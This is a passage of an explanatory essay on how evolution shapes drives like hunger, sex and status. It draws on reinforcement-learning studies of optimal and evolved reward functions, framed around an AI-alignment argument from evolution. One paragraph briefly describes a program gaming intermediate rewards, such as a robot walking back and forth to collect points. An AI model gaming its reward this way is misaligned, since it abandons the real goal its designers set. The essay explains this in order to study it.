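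The woman in this example eats 400 kilocalories more than she estimates is best for her reproduction. On average she leaves more offspring this way than she would by following her estimate, even though she appears to be giving up offspring for food and might say so herself. A willingness to trade expected children for food or comfort is therefore weak evidence that selection went wrong, at least in conditions like the ancestral ones. Rayo and Robson accept that contraception and other modern changes may have made the arrangement less than optimal.

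The balance shifts with $\lambda$, so that she should care only about offspring if inherited information is useless, and only about the drive if her own information is useless. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Polar bears frighten hikers more than rivers do, although rivers are more dangerous over a whole trip because hikers encounter so many. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so a strong inherited fear does little harm. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and the right choice depends on the state of the river that day.

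Both models keep a desire for offspring and add other drives to it. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person who attached no value to reproductive success would do worse, and Rayo and Robson's formula includes fitness as a separate term. Rayo and Robson note that a motive based only on a person's actions and the state of the world could produce the same behaviour, since fitness depends on both. Still, these models show only that a drive for inclusive fitness would not be enough by itself, while the argument from evolution claims that humans have no such drive at all. Its complete absence needs a further explanation, such as Yudkowsky's suggestion that brains learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could plan.

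### The best reward function for a learner

The economists' models describe a single decision by someone who already has beliefs. Animals also have to learn, and reinforcement learning offers a way to study which primary rewards make a learner succeed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a definition of the best reward function for this purpose, and in 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further:

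$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

In the formula, a learning agent $A$ with a reward function $r$ spends its whole lifetime learning in an environment $E$, drawn at random from the range $P$ of environments it might be born into. The fitness function $F$ scores the history $h$ of that lifetime. The best reward function, $r^*$, is the one with the highest average score across many such environments. The agent learns only from $r$ and never receives the fitness score.

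One of the candidate reward functions rewards only fitness, so by definition the best candidate can't do worse than that one. The experiments show how much better it can do and what it rewards.

In the 2009 experiments, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. In the first experiment, food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. Eating raises the agent's fitness by one each time, and drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or full and thirsty or not thirsty.

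Many of these reward functions beat the best fitness-only one, and all that did penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the penalty for thirst was 0.04. Performance dropped quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. When it was too large, the agent spent so much effort avoiding thirst that it ate too little. A useful drive can therefore do harm if its strength is wrong, and a drive that evolved for one balance of needs may be too strong or too weak for another.

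In the boxes experiment, the agent gets food by opening either of two boxes in corners of the same grid. A closed box normally contains food, and once the agent opens it, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in the first half can affect its fitness directly. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box opened. Agents with this reward spent the first half of life opening empty boxes. When food arrived, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, so they began eating at almost their full rate, while agents with a fitness-only reward had to start learning at that point.

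This looks a lot like play, and real animals behave similarly. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to do so, and in which monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Curiosity seems to be a primary reward, as in the simulation, rather than something animals learn to like because exploring has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that connection. A learned reward also fades unless the animal keeps encountering it together with the thing it predicts, and the appeal of exploring doesn't fade in this way.

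### A foraging agent that fitness alone could not teach

The largest effect comes from the 2010 foraging test. The grid has nine squares in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees the worm only when they are on the same square. It plans using counts of what has followed each of its actions, but it has no memory of which corridors it has just searched. As a result, it keeps expecting food where it has found food before.

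Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts:

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 just after the agent has eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this position. The second part is larger for actions the agent has not tried recently. The table gives the number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 randomly generated environments.

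| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on untried actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating typically found one worm and then got stuck. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The best reward function put almost seven times as much weight on trying neglected actions as on eating, although only eating counted toward fitness.

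The result depends on the agent's limitations. An agent that remembered which corridors it had just visited could search them in order with no desire except to eat, and on this grid it could catch more than 1,000 worms in the same time. Singh and colleagues say more generally that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead an agent to the best behaviour if it lived long enough in an unchanging environment, and if its learning method and view of its situation were good enough to find that behaviour. Even then, a drive could help by speeding up the learning, because fitness depends on behaviour over the whole life, not just at the end. Fitness alone is enough under conditions similar to the economists', in which the creature knows, or can find out in time, how its actions lead to offspring.

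Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between basic drives and curiosity or play. Sex is more closely linked to reproduction than childhood play is, but both only predict reproductive success. Selection can favour learners that find either one rewarding, to the extent that this reward leads them to leave more descendants.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

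Engineers also add intermediate rewards, like the points for captured pieces in the chess example, and the program may then pursue those rewards instead of the real goal. A robot that gets a point for every step toward a door, and loses none for a step away, can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without this danger. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, for example a higher one the closer the robot is to the door. For each move from $s$ to $s'$ the robot then receives an extra reward of

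$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. When one adds up these extras over a whole run, with discounting, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. (In a run that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The robot cannot change where it started, so the extras raise or lower the total for every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best without them is still best with them.

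This method, potential-based shaping, speeds up learning, but its effect is temporary. Singh and colleagues report that Eric Wiewiora later proved it equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates of each action's value, which experience eventually overwrites. It would not have helped much in their tests. In the boxes experiment, an early tendency to open boxes could have worn off during the 10,000 steps without food. In the foraging experiment, the best plan the agent could form from a fitness-only reward was the one that got it stuck, and shaping is designed not to change the best plan.

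The rewards that did help changed what the agent was trying to do. Human drives appear to do the same, since people who know that diet soda has no calories still enjoy it. If sweetness had been only a shaping reward, its appeal should have faded as people learned what leads to surviving children. A drive's permanence makes it useful to a limited learner, but also allows it to persist after it stops promoting reproduction.

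### Letting reward functions evolve

A search over every candidate shows that a good reward function exists, but not that mutation and selection would find it. Several researchers have therefore evolved reward functions in simulation. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman gave each of their simulated creatures two small neural networks. The first was fixed from birth and rated the creature's situation. The second chose actions and learned from those ratings. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes how parents passed on both networks with mutations, so that the ratings could improve over generations.

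Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya published a more natural version in 2024, in which no one scores the agents. Agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more offspring, and each inherits its parent's reward function with small changes. Starting from random values, the populations evolved a reward for eating. The reward for moving sometimes became slightly negative, as one would expect when movement uses energy, but sometimes it became strongly positive and made the agents wastefully active. Selection can evidently settle on a drive that works well enough despite serious drawbacks. The economists' models exclude this possibility by assuming that selection has already produced the best drives.

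*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) shows how sensitive evolved rewards can be. Agents trained on two puzzles in which they had to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. They always received a reward for success. Four evolutionary methods searched for schedules that varied the strength of three additional rewards during training: for having any effect on the world, for novelty, and for being close to the goal. Each method ran for 15 generations with a population of 12 schedules, and every test of a schedule required training an agent from scratch. New agents then trained with the winning schedules from ten random starting points.

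On the first puzzle, agents with the best evolved schedule scored 0.744, against 0.668 for agents with the success reward alone. On the second, the scores were 0.902 and 0.871, but schedules from two of the four search methods averaged only 0.266, because seven of the ten agents never succeeded. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests. Based on the spread of the scores, the first improvement is about one and a half standard errors and the second less than one, so chance could account for both. The harm from badly chosen rewards is much clearer. When all three extra rewards had equal and constant weight, every agent scored zero on both puzzles, possibly because agents could collect the small bonuses at every step, while reaching the goal ended the episode.

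On both puzzles, all four methods made novelty the strongest of the three extra rewards at the start of training. This fits the foraging result, where the agent needed an incentive to explore before it could learn anything from a reward for success.

None of these experiments can show which drives evolution would invent, because the experimenters supplied the list of options. The foraging agent could evolve a preference for neglected actions because Singh and colleagues had guessed that systematic exploration would help and included it as one of two ingredients. They also picked the reward values in the boxes test after some experience with it, and set the rate at which boxes close so that running between two boxes would work better than waiting at one. Muszyński and colleagues evolved rewards for the video game Pong from a list of eight. Other researchers have evolved small programs that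 compute the reward, which allows many more possibilities, but someone still has to decide what the programs can refer to. Biological evolution had no such list. Brain circuits that could detect sweetness or novelty had to evolve before selection could adjust how rewarding sweetness and novelty were.

Averaging also makes the search easier than natural selection. In the foraging test, Singh and colleagues measured each reward function over 200 lifetimes, so they could confidently tell a good one from a poor one. In nature, chance eliminates most new mutations that have only a small advantage. An advantage as large as the one in the foraging test would almost certainly still spread, but a fine adjustment to a drive, such as changing a thirst penalty from 0.04 to 0.05, would take far longer and might never happen in a small population.

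### Rewarding the spread of genes directly

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, tried the opposite approach and made gene-level fitness itself the reward. Their agents live on a grid where they gather food, attack each other and reproduce. At every step, a living agent $i$ receives

$$r^i_t = \sum_{j} k(g^i, g^j)$$

where the sum runs over all agents alive at the next step, the agent itself included, and $k$ is the fraction of genes that $i$ and $j$ have in common. An agent with two living copies of itself and one half-related companion would get 3.5. When it dies, it receives a last payment equal to the discounted total of matching genes in all later steps. Abrantes and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents on this reward, with no evolved drives in between.

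The method worked. In a version where offspring are exact copies of a single parent, the agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and as the grid filled up they killed many of their own relatives. Later they learned to spare relatives and attack only others. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their stored food on to the family. When Abrantes and colleagues put these trained families on the same grid as families from a standard evolutionary algorithm, the trained families consistently drove the others to extinction. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since the standard algorithm wasn't designed for competitors that are also learning.

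This is consistent with the foraging test, where a fitness-only reward was nearly useless. Drives are useful when agents lack information about their fitness, and the program gave these agents most of that information. They didn't have to wait for births to learn, because they received a reward at every step that rose and fell with the number of living relatives. The run with the richest behaviour used an even denser version of this reward. The agents could also see how closely each neighbour was related to them, how large their family was and how many agents were alive in total.

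Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is possible only inside a simulation. Computing it requires reading the genes of every living agent at every moment and, when an agent dies, estimating how many copies of its genes will exist afterwards. The woman with the berry has no organ that could do this, but she can taste whether the berry is sweet.

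## How hunger, sexual desire and status-seeking work

Taste only partly determines whether the woman eats the berry. Her brain also responds to how much energy her body has stored and, a little later, to what has reached her intestine. Hunger starts from physical quantities like these, which a body can measure. Sexual desire depends much more on cues from other people, and a desire for status depends on other people's opinions. The less directly the body can measure a drive's target, the harder it is to show which parts of the drive are inborn.

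### Hunger

Much of what researchers know about hunger comes from studying AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the mouse brain named after a protein they release. They become more active when glucose is scarce, when fat tissue releases less of the hormone leptin, and when the stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin, all signs that energy is running low. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy these neurons. Mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally, so a young brain can apparently produce hunger in some other way.

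AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) investigated how these neurons can cause a mouse to eat if they stop firing before the meal begins. They engineered mice whose AgRP neurons fire in response to light. They kept the light on for an hour while well-fed mice had no food, then switched it off and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

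Even one minute of light raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off after about half an hour. The effect was only modestly weaker when the food came 30 minutes late. Stimulated mice also worked harder for food. On average, they pressed a lever that delivered food 223 times and a lever that did nothing 28 times. Chen and colleagues infer that AgRP activity gradually builds up a lasting hungry state elsewhere in the brain. Thirst doesn't seem to work this way. Mice drank heavily while light was activating their thirst neurons, but an hour of stimulation before they had access to water didn't change how much they drank.

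This hungry state includes a stronger response to food. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning, in mice. Activating AgRP neurons did not by itself trigger a sustained release of dopamine, but it increased the release when food appeared and reduced it when the mice received cocaine. Chocolate pellets produced a modest response when they were unfamiliar and a much larger one after the mice had some experience with them, so hunger seems to amplify what an animal has learned about a food.

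When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the following half-hour. Suppressing them between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. Based on their results, Bacharach and colleagues think hunger feels bad in itself but leads an animal to seek food by making eating much more rewarding.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

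Dopamine also helps an animal learn what leads to food. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave like one term in a reinforcement learning method called temporal-difference learning:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value the learner expected from its situation, $r$ is the reward it then received, and $V(s')$ is the value it expects from its new situation. The prediction error, $\delta$, is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. After each step, the learner moves $V(s)$ part of the way toward the better estimate given by $r$ and $V(s')$.

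Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. The first time, it expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. If the monkey corrects half of its error each time, the tone's value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Eventually the juice no longer surprises the monkey, and the dopamine response occurs instead at the tone, which the monkey could not predict. If the juice then doesn't arrive, dopamine activity dips below its usual level.

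In this way value spreads backwards from food to whatever reliably comes before it, such as the path to a berry patch. The process handles delays of seconds or minutes well, but a child's survival ten years later is far too distant from any one meal to produce a useful error.

Dopamine is therefore not the reward function, since $\delta$ differs from $r$. It may also track more than reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to them. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though a controversial one. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't explain what makes juice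 rewarding.

### A reward based on the body's needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. They describe the body's state $H$ as a list of quantities $h_i$, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level or setpoint $h_i^*$. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from its setpoints:

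$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The reward for an outcome that changes the state by $K$ is the resulting fall in the drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

For example, suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and the woman is 10 units short of energy and eats a meal that provides 5. Her drive falls from 100 to 25, a reward of 75. A second identical meal brings a reward of only 25, and a third would be a punishment because it takes her past the setpoint. If she had also been 10 units short of water, the reward from the first meal would have been about 38, because one unmet need reduces the reward from satisfying another. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments with the same pattern, in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

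An animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body stable. If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, the discounted sum of all future rewards works out to

$$\sum_t \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal cannot change $D_0$, the drive it starts with, so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, rewards would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the total would depend only on the body's starting and final states. A week of near-starvation followed by a feast would then be as good as a week of regular meals.

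Learning also lets an animal act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

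The theory takes the setpoints as given and, as Hamidi and Deacon (2026) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, leaves their origin to evolution. They also doubt that a drive is a quantity to maximize. Body temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, so a drive may work more like a constraint, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death below some level. The best way to satisfy such a constraint can be to choose at random, for instance foraging half the time. Maximizing a single expected reward never requires randomness, because at least one of the best policies is always deterministic.

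### Sweetness and calories

Digestion is slow, so an animal that had to wait for its energy level to rise would have trouble learning which food had helped. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain instead calculates the reward from an estimate of the food's nutritional value, $\hat{K}$, based on taste and smell. The animal learns from this estimate, but the food's actual nutrients determine when it is full.

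An experiment with thirsty animals supports this separation. They had learned to peck a green key for water. After that key stopped working, pecking a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water in the mouth learned to use the yellow key, although both routes satisfied thirst equally well. Food injected into a vein likewise doesn't reward an animal, even though it provides energy. Saccharin is rewarding without providing energy, because its taste leads the brain to expect nutrients.

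Some sensors, however, respond differently to saccharin and sugar. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without sweet taste receptors still come to prefer sugar. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) traces the preference to cells in the wall of the upper intestine. These cells respond to both sugar and sweetener, but they use a different chemical messenger for each to signal the vagus nerve, which runs to the brain. When the researchers blocked the messenger for sugar, mice no longer preferred sugar to sweetener.

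The preference takes time to develop. *Learning of food preferences* describes two-day tests in which mice had one bottle of glucose and one of the sweetener acesulfame K. They drank similar amounts of both at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. This learning is separate from the inborn attraction to sweetness. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, silencing the nerve pathway from the gut prevents mice from learning to prefer sugar but does not affect their liking for sweet tastes.

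The gut provides a second proxy for calories, which corrects some of the first one's errors but adds others. Its cells respond when a transporter protein carries glucose into them. Buchanan and colleagues used a modified sugar that enters through the same transporter but provides no energy, and the vagus nerve responded as it does to real sugar. Mice also learn to prefer this kind of sugar to a sweetener. Fructose has calories but produced no response in the nerve, because it enters cells by another route.

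These results are mostly from mice, and they don't all agree. Several experiments found that animals still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose after branches of their vagus nerve were cut. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent findings don't establish how children choose food. Still, the findings complicate the example of diet soda, which tastes rewarding because it activates sweet receptors on the tongue but probably lacks a further reward that sugar would provide in the gut.

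### Sexual desire, attachment and the wish for children

Hormones make an animal responsive to potential mates, and the sight, smell, sound and touch of a mate then arouse it. Going without sex doesn't make an animal sick, as going without food does, and no organ detects whether a mating will produce young. In female rats, the hormones that accompany ovulation also make them willing to mate. The connection is looser in women, who have sex throughout the menstrual cycle. In 2013, James Roney and Zachary Simmons tracked women's hormones and found that desire tended to be higher when estradiol was high and lower when progesterone was high.

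Sexual activity is rewarding in itself, whatever it leads to. In 1951 Fred Sheffield and two colleagues let inexperienced male rats mount receptive females but separated them before ejaculation. The males still learned to run to the females, even though these encounters could not produce offspring or relieve sexual tension. Contraception similarly lets people enjoy sex without reproducing.

Animals learn some of what attracts them. Tod Kippin, James Pfaus and colleagues gave male rats their first sexual experience with females that smelled of almond, and the males later preferred females with that smell. The smell had accompanied a strong reward, though it doesn't indicate fertility.

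It is harder to tell which human preferences are inborn. David Buss surveyed about 10,000 people in 37 cultures for a study published in 1989. On average, men put more weight on youth and good looks in a partner, and women put more on earning prospects. Buss interpreted men's preferences as responses to cues of fertility. Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood reanalysed his data ten years later and found smaller differences between men and women in societies with more gender equality, especially in how much they valued a partner's earnings. Social roles therefore seem to explain at least part of the pattern. People's stated preferences are also poor predictors of whom they choose at speed-dating events.

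Attachment, rather than sexual desire, keeps a couple together, and it seems to involve partly separate mechanisms. The best evidence comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs after mating. Oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that also act in the brain, influence this bonding. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues increased the number of vasopressin receptors in the forebrains of male meadow voles, which don't normally form pairs, and the males began to prefer their partners. But in a 2023 study, prairie voles bred without oxytocin receptors still formed bonds, so no single hormone explains attachment. Human couples can stay attached for decades without children, as we would expect if the bond's target is the partner.

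There is much better evidence for a desire to look after babies than for a desire to have them. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups, but begin to care for them after about a week of contact. Hormonal changes around birth make mothers care for pups immediately. In a 2001 experiment, most rat mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred a chamber they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine, though by day 16 most preferred the cocaine chamber. People may also find babies rewarding. In a 2009 study, Melanie Glocker and colleagues showed altered photographs of babies to women who had no children. Faces with more exaggerated baby features, such as large eyes and round cheeks, produced more activity in a brain region involved in reward.

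A drive of this kind needs a baby to respond to. As far as anyone knows, other animals don't understand that mating leads to birth, so they could not have evolved a deliberate wish to conceive. Humans understand the connection, and some report a sudden physical longing for a baby. Gary and Sandra Brase studied this "baby fever" in 2012 and found it in both sexes, more often in women. It became stronger after pleasant contact with babies and weaker after unpleasant contact. People may have a separate drive for children, or the wish for a child may come from the drive to care for infants, combined with knowledge of where babies come from and the expectations of family and friends. Researchers can't use self-reports to distinguish between these explanations. Adoption can satisfy many people who want a child.

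### Targets that the genome does not describe

A newly hatched chick needs to stay near its mother, but its genome can't contain a picture of her. Konrad Lorenz showed in the 1930s that goslings would follow him if he was the first moving thing they saw. This process, called imprinting, lets a drive have a target that no ancestor encountered.

Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found in the 1980s that imprinting in chicks has an inborn component and a learned one. Chicks hatched and kept in the dark tended to approach a stuffed hen rather than a red box or a hen with its parts jumbled. The attraction depended on the head and neck, and the head of a duck or even a polecat worked about as well. The chick then learns the details of whatever it follows. Damage to one region of the forebrain prevents this learning but leaves the initial attraction intact. A crude detector is enough because, in nature,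 the first head and neck near a hatchling nearly always belong to its mother.

Sexual preferences can also depend on early experience. In a study published in 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep. As adults, the males preferred mates of their foster mother's species, even after years among their own. The females' preference for the foster species was weaker and reversed within a year or two. The animals' genomes apparently specified something closer to "mates resemble the animal that raised you" than to a description of a sheep or a goat.

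Humans seem to use early experience to avoid mating with siblings. No one can see relatedness directly, but children who grow up in the same household are usually siblings. Some families in Taiwan used to adopt an infant girl and raise her alongside the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults, especially when the girl was adopted very young. Growing up together apparently reduced their attraction to each other, even though they were unrelated and their families wanted the marriage.

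Crude detectors also explain why an artificial object can be more attractive than the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at their parents' red-spotted bills. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that the chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like a female beetle, had small bumps like those on her wing covers, and were far larger than she was.

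Selection adjusts a detector only to things that animals encounter. Suppose the eggs in a species' nests are 50 to 60 millimetres long, and larger eggs tend to produce healthier chicks. A bird that always prefers the larger egg will choose well. A bird that prefers larger eggs only up to 60 millimetres will make the same choices, so selection cannot favour it unless larger eggs appear in the nest. If someone puts a 100-millimetre egg there, the bird with the simpler rule, which has no upper limit, will try to sit on it.

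Modern food may affect people in the same way, though the evidence is less direct. In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues asked people to bid for snacks. The participants bid more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for equally familiar, equally liked snacks with the same calories from only one of the two. Apart from milk, few natural foods contain a lot of both.

### Status

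A person cannot taste or smell other people's respect, so she has to infer it from who asks her advice, gives way to her or laughs at her. She also has to learn what earns respect in her community, so the genome can specify even less of the target for status than for food or sex.

People can gain high rank through dominance, by intimidating others, or through prestige, which others freely give to those whose skills or knowledge they value. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew this distinction in 2001. Many other primates have dominance hierarchies. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) suggest that prestige developed because deferring to skilled people gave human ancestors opportunities to learn from them.

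In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) review research on prestige but not dominance. They call a motive fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being, it leads to a wide range of behaviour, it isn't a by-product of another motive, and it exists across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria.

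Some of the evidence on status is strong. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected reported greater well-being, even after the researchers controlled for people's sense of belonging. When business students graduated and joined new groups, their well-being rose or fell with their status. A review of 208 stress experiments found that tasks in which others might judge a participant badly raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without an audience.

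None of the four criteria requires the desire for status to be inborn. Anderson and colleagues note that people everywhere could learn to want high status because it brings attention, influence and resources in every society. Their test of whether the desire is a by-product of other motives focuses on the need to belong, so it doesn't rule out that people want status for the help and money that come with it. They also say there is little cross-cultural research. In one study of real groups, only 55% of participants wanted to be at or near the top. Later experiments suggested that people who chose a lower rank did so because they thought the group expected it, but this explanation also makes it harder to refute the claim that the desire is universal.

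Evidence from animals and small children is less open to this objection. In 2005 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that thirsty male macaques accepted less juice in exchange for seeing the faces of high-ranking males, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. Toddlers in a 2018 experiment preferred a puppet that others gave way to, but not one that got its way by force. These results suggest that primates pay attention to rank and that children distinguish prestige from dominance very early, but they don't show that anyone is born wanting high rank.

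### Why satisfaction is relative and fades

Hunger goes away when a person has eaten enough, but respect doesn't seem to satisfy people in the same way. In an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, participants who were told they had high status in their industry cared more than other participants about receiving respect from their opponent in a negotiation. People also compare themselves with others, and many say they would accept a lower income if it were higher than everyone else's. *Striving for superiority* describes an experiment with 226 people in which participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did.

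*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) offers an explanation that applies to any kind of success. It treats happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing possible actions, with limited range and precision. Suppose the woman can distinguish only 100 levels of satisfaction. If these cover 0 to 10,000 kilocalories of food a day, each level spans 100 kilocalories, and she will usually feel no difference between a place that yields 2,000 and one that yields 2,040. If they cover only 1,900 to 2,100, each level spans 2 kilocalories, and the better place feels 20 levels better.

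The narrow scale is useful only while her opportunities stay near 2,000. If she moves to richer country where every place yields around 3,000, they will all feel equally perfect until the scale moves up. Rayo and Becker show that the best scale centres on a reference point that changes with evidence about what a person could achieve. Her own past success is part of that evidence, so she gets used to good fortune and her happiness keeps returning to its long-term average, however well she does. The reference point also responds to her neighbours' success, which is why their good fortune can make her less satisfied with her own.

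Dopamine responses behave similarly over shorter periods. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, explains that each unexpectedly good reward raises an animal's predictions, so the next one has to be better to produce the same response. A disappointment lowers the predictions, and a smaller reward can then produce a positive response.

A person might therefore compare her income with her neighbours' because she wants to rank above them, or because their income affects what she expects for herself. Anderson and colleagues favour the first explanation because people care most about their relative position in visible things that bring respect, such as income and attractiveness, and least about how their holidays compare in length. However, visible things are also the easiest to compare, so the second explanation could produce the same pattern. Both mechanisms may well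 operate together.

### Acquired wants

People also want money, scientific truth and the welfare of strangers, none of which could be a built-in reward the way sweetness is. Prediction errors easily explain some of these wants. In a 1930s study, chimpanzees worked for poker chips they could exchange for grapes, because the chips had come to predict food. Money could become attractive in the same way.

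This may not explain everything. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) criticizes two standard views of reward. On the first, only food, sex and other inborn rewards count. A mathematician's work would then be just a means to such rewards, and an ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced the reward signal, which most people reject on reflection. On the second, acquired goals such as proving a theorem are rewards too. But some learning process must have produced those goals, and that process would have needed a reward of its own.

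De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about how valuable things are, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away they are. A person who knows that a signal is misleading can discount it, as she would an optical illusion. Someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite. This fits the way people reason about their desires, but De Font-Reaulx defines the "basic value" behind the signals only by its role in motivation, which leaves open what it is. He also acknowledges that learning goes wrong when the signals are consistently misleading, for example if healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar.

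Acquired wants can override inborn dislikes. In the 1970s Paul Rozin studied a Mexican village where people enjoyed chilli peppers, whose burn young children dislike. Children learned to like chilli over several years of eating with older people who enjoyed it. The village's dogs and pigs regularly ate scraps seasoned with chilli, but almost none came to prefer it.

Status can turn almost anything into a goal. Anderson and colleagues report that people gain respect through hunting skill in many small-scale societies, and that Tsimane' men in the Amazon who earn more spend a larger share of their income on conspicuous goods such as watches and radios. The inborn part of the drive may be little more than a sensitivity to other people's respect, with each community determining what earns it. That would help explain poetry, monasticism and chess, which Grunewald thought no one could have predicted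 from selection. A community that honours large families can also lead people to want descendants, even if people have no inborn drive to have them.

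## Whether humans pursue fitness after all

We can't tell from people's drives alone how closely their behaviour tracks fitness. A person with no inborn wish for descendants could still raise about as many children as she can, if her desires for food, sex and status and her community's expectations all led her to do so. Some writers on AI think human behaviour has tracked fitness closely enough that the argument from evolution starts from a false or misleading premise.

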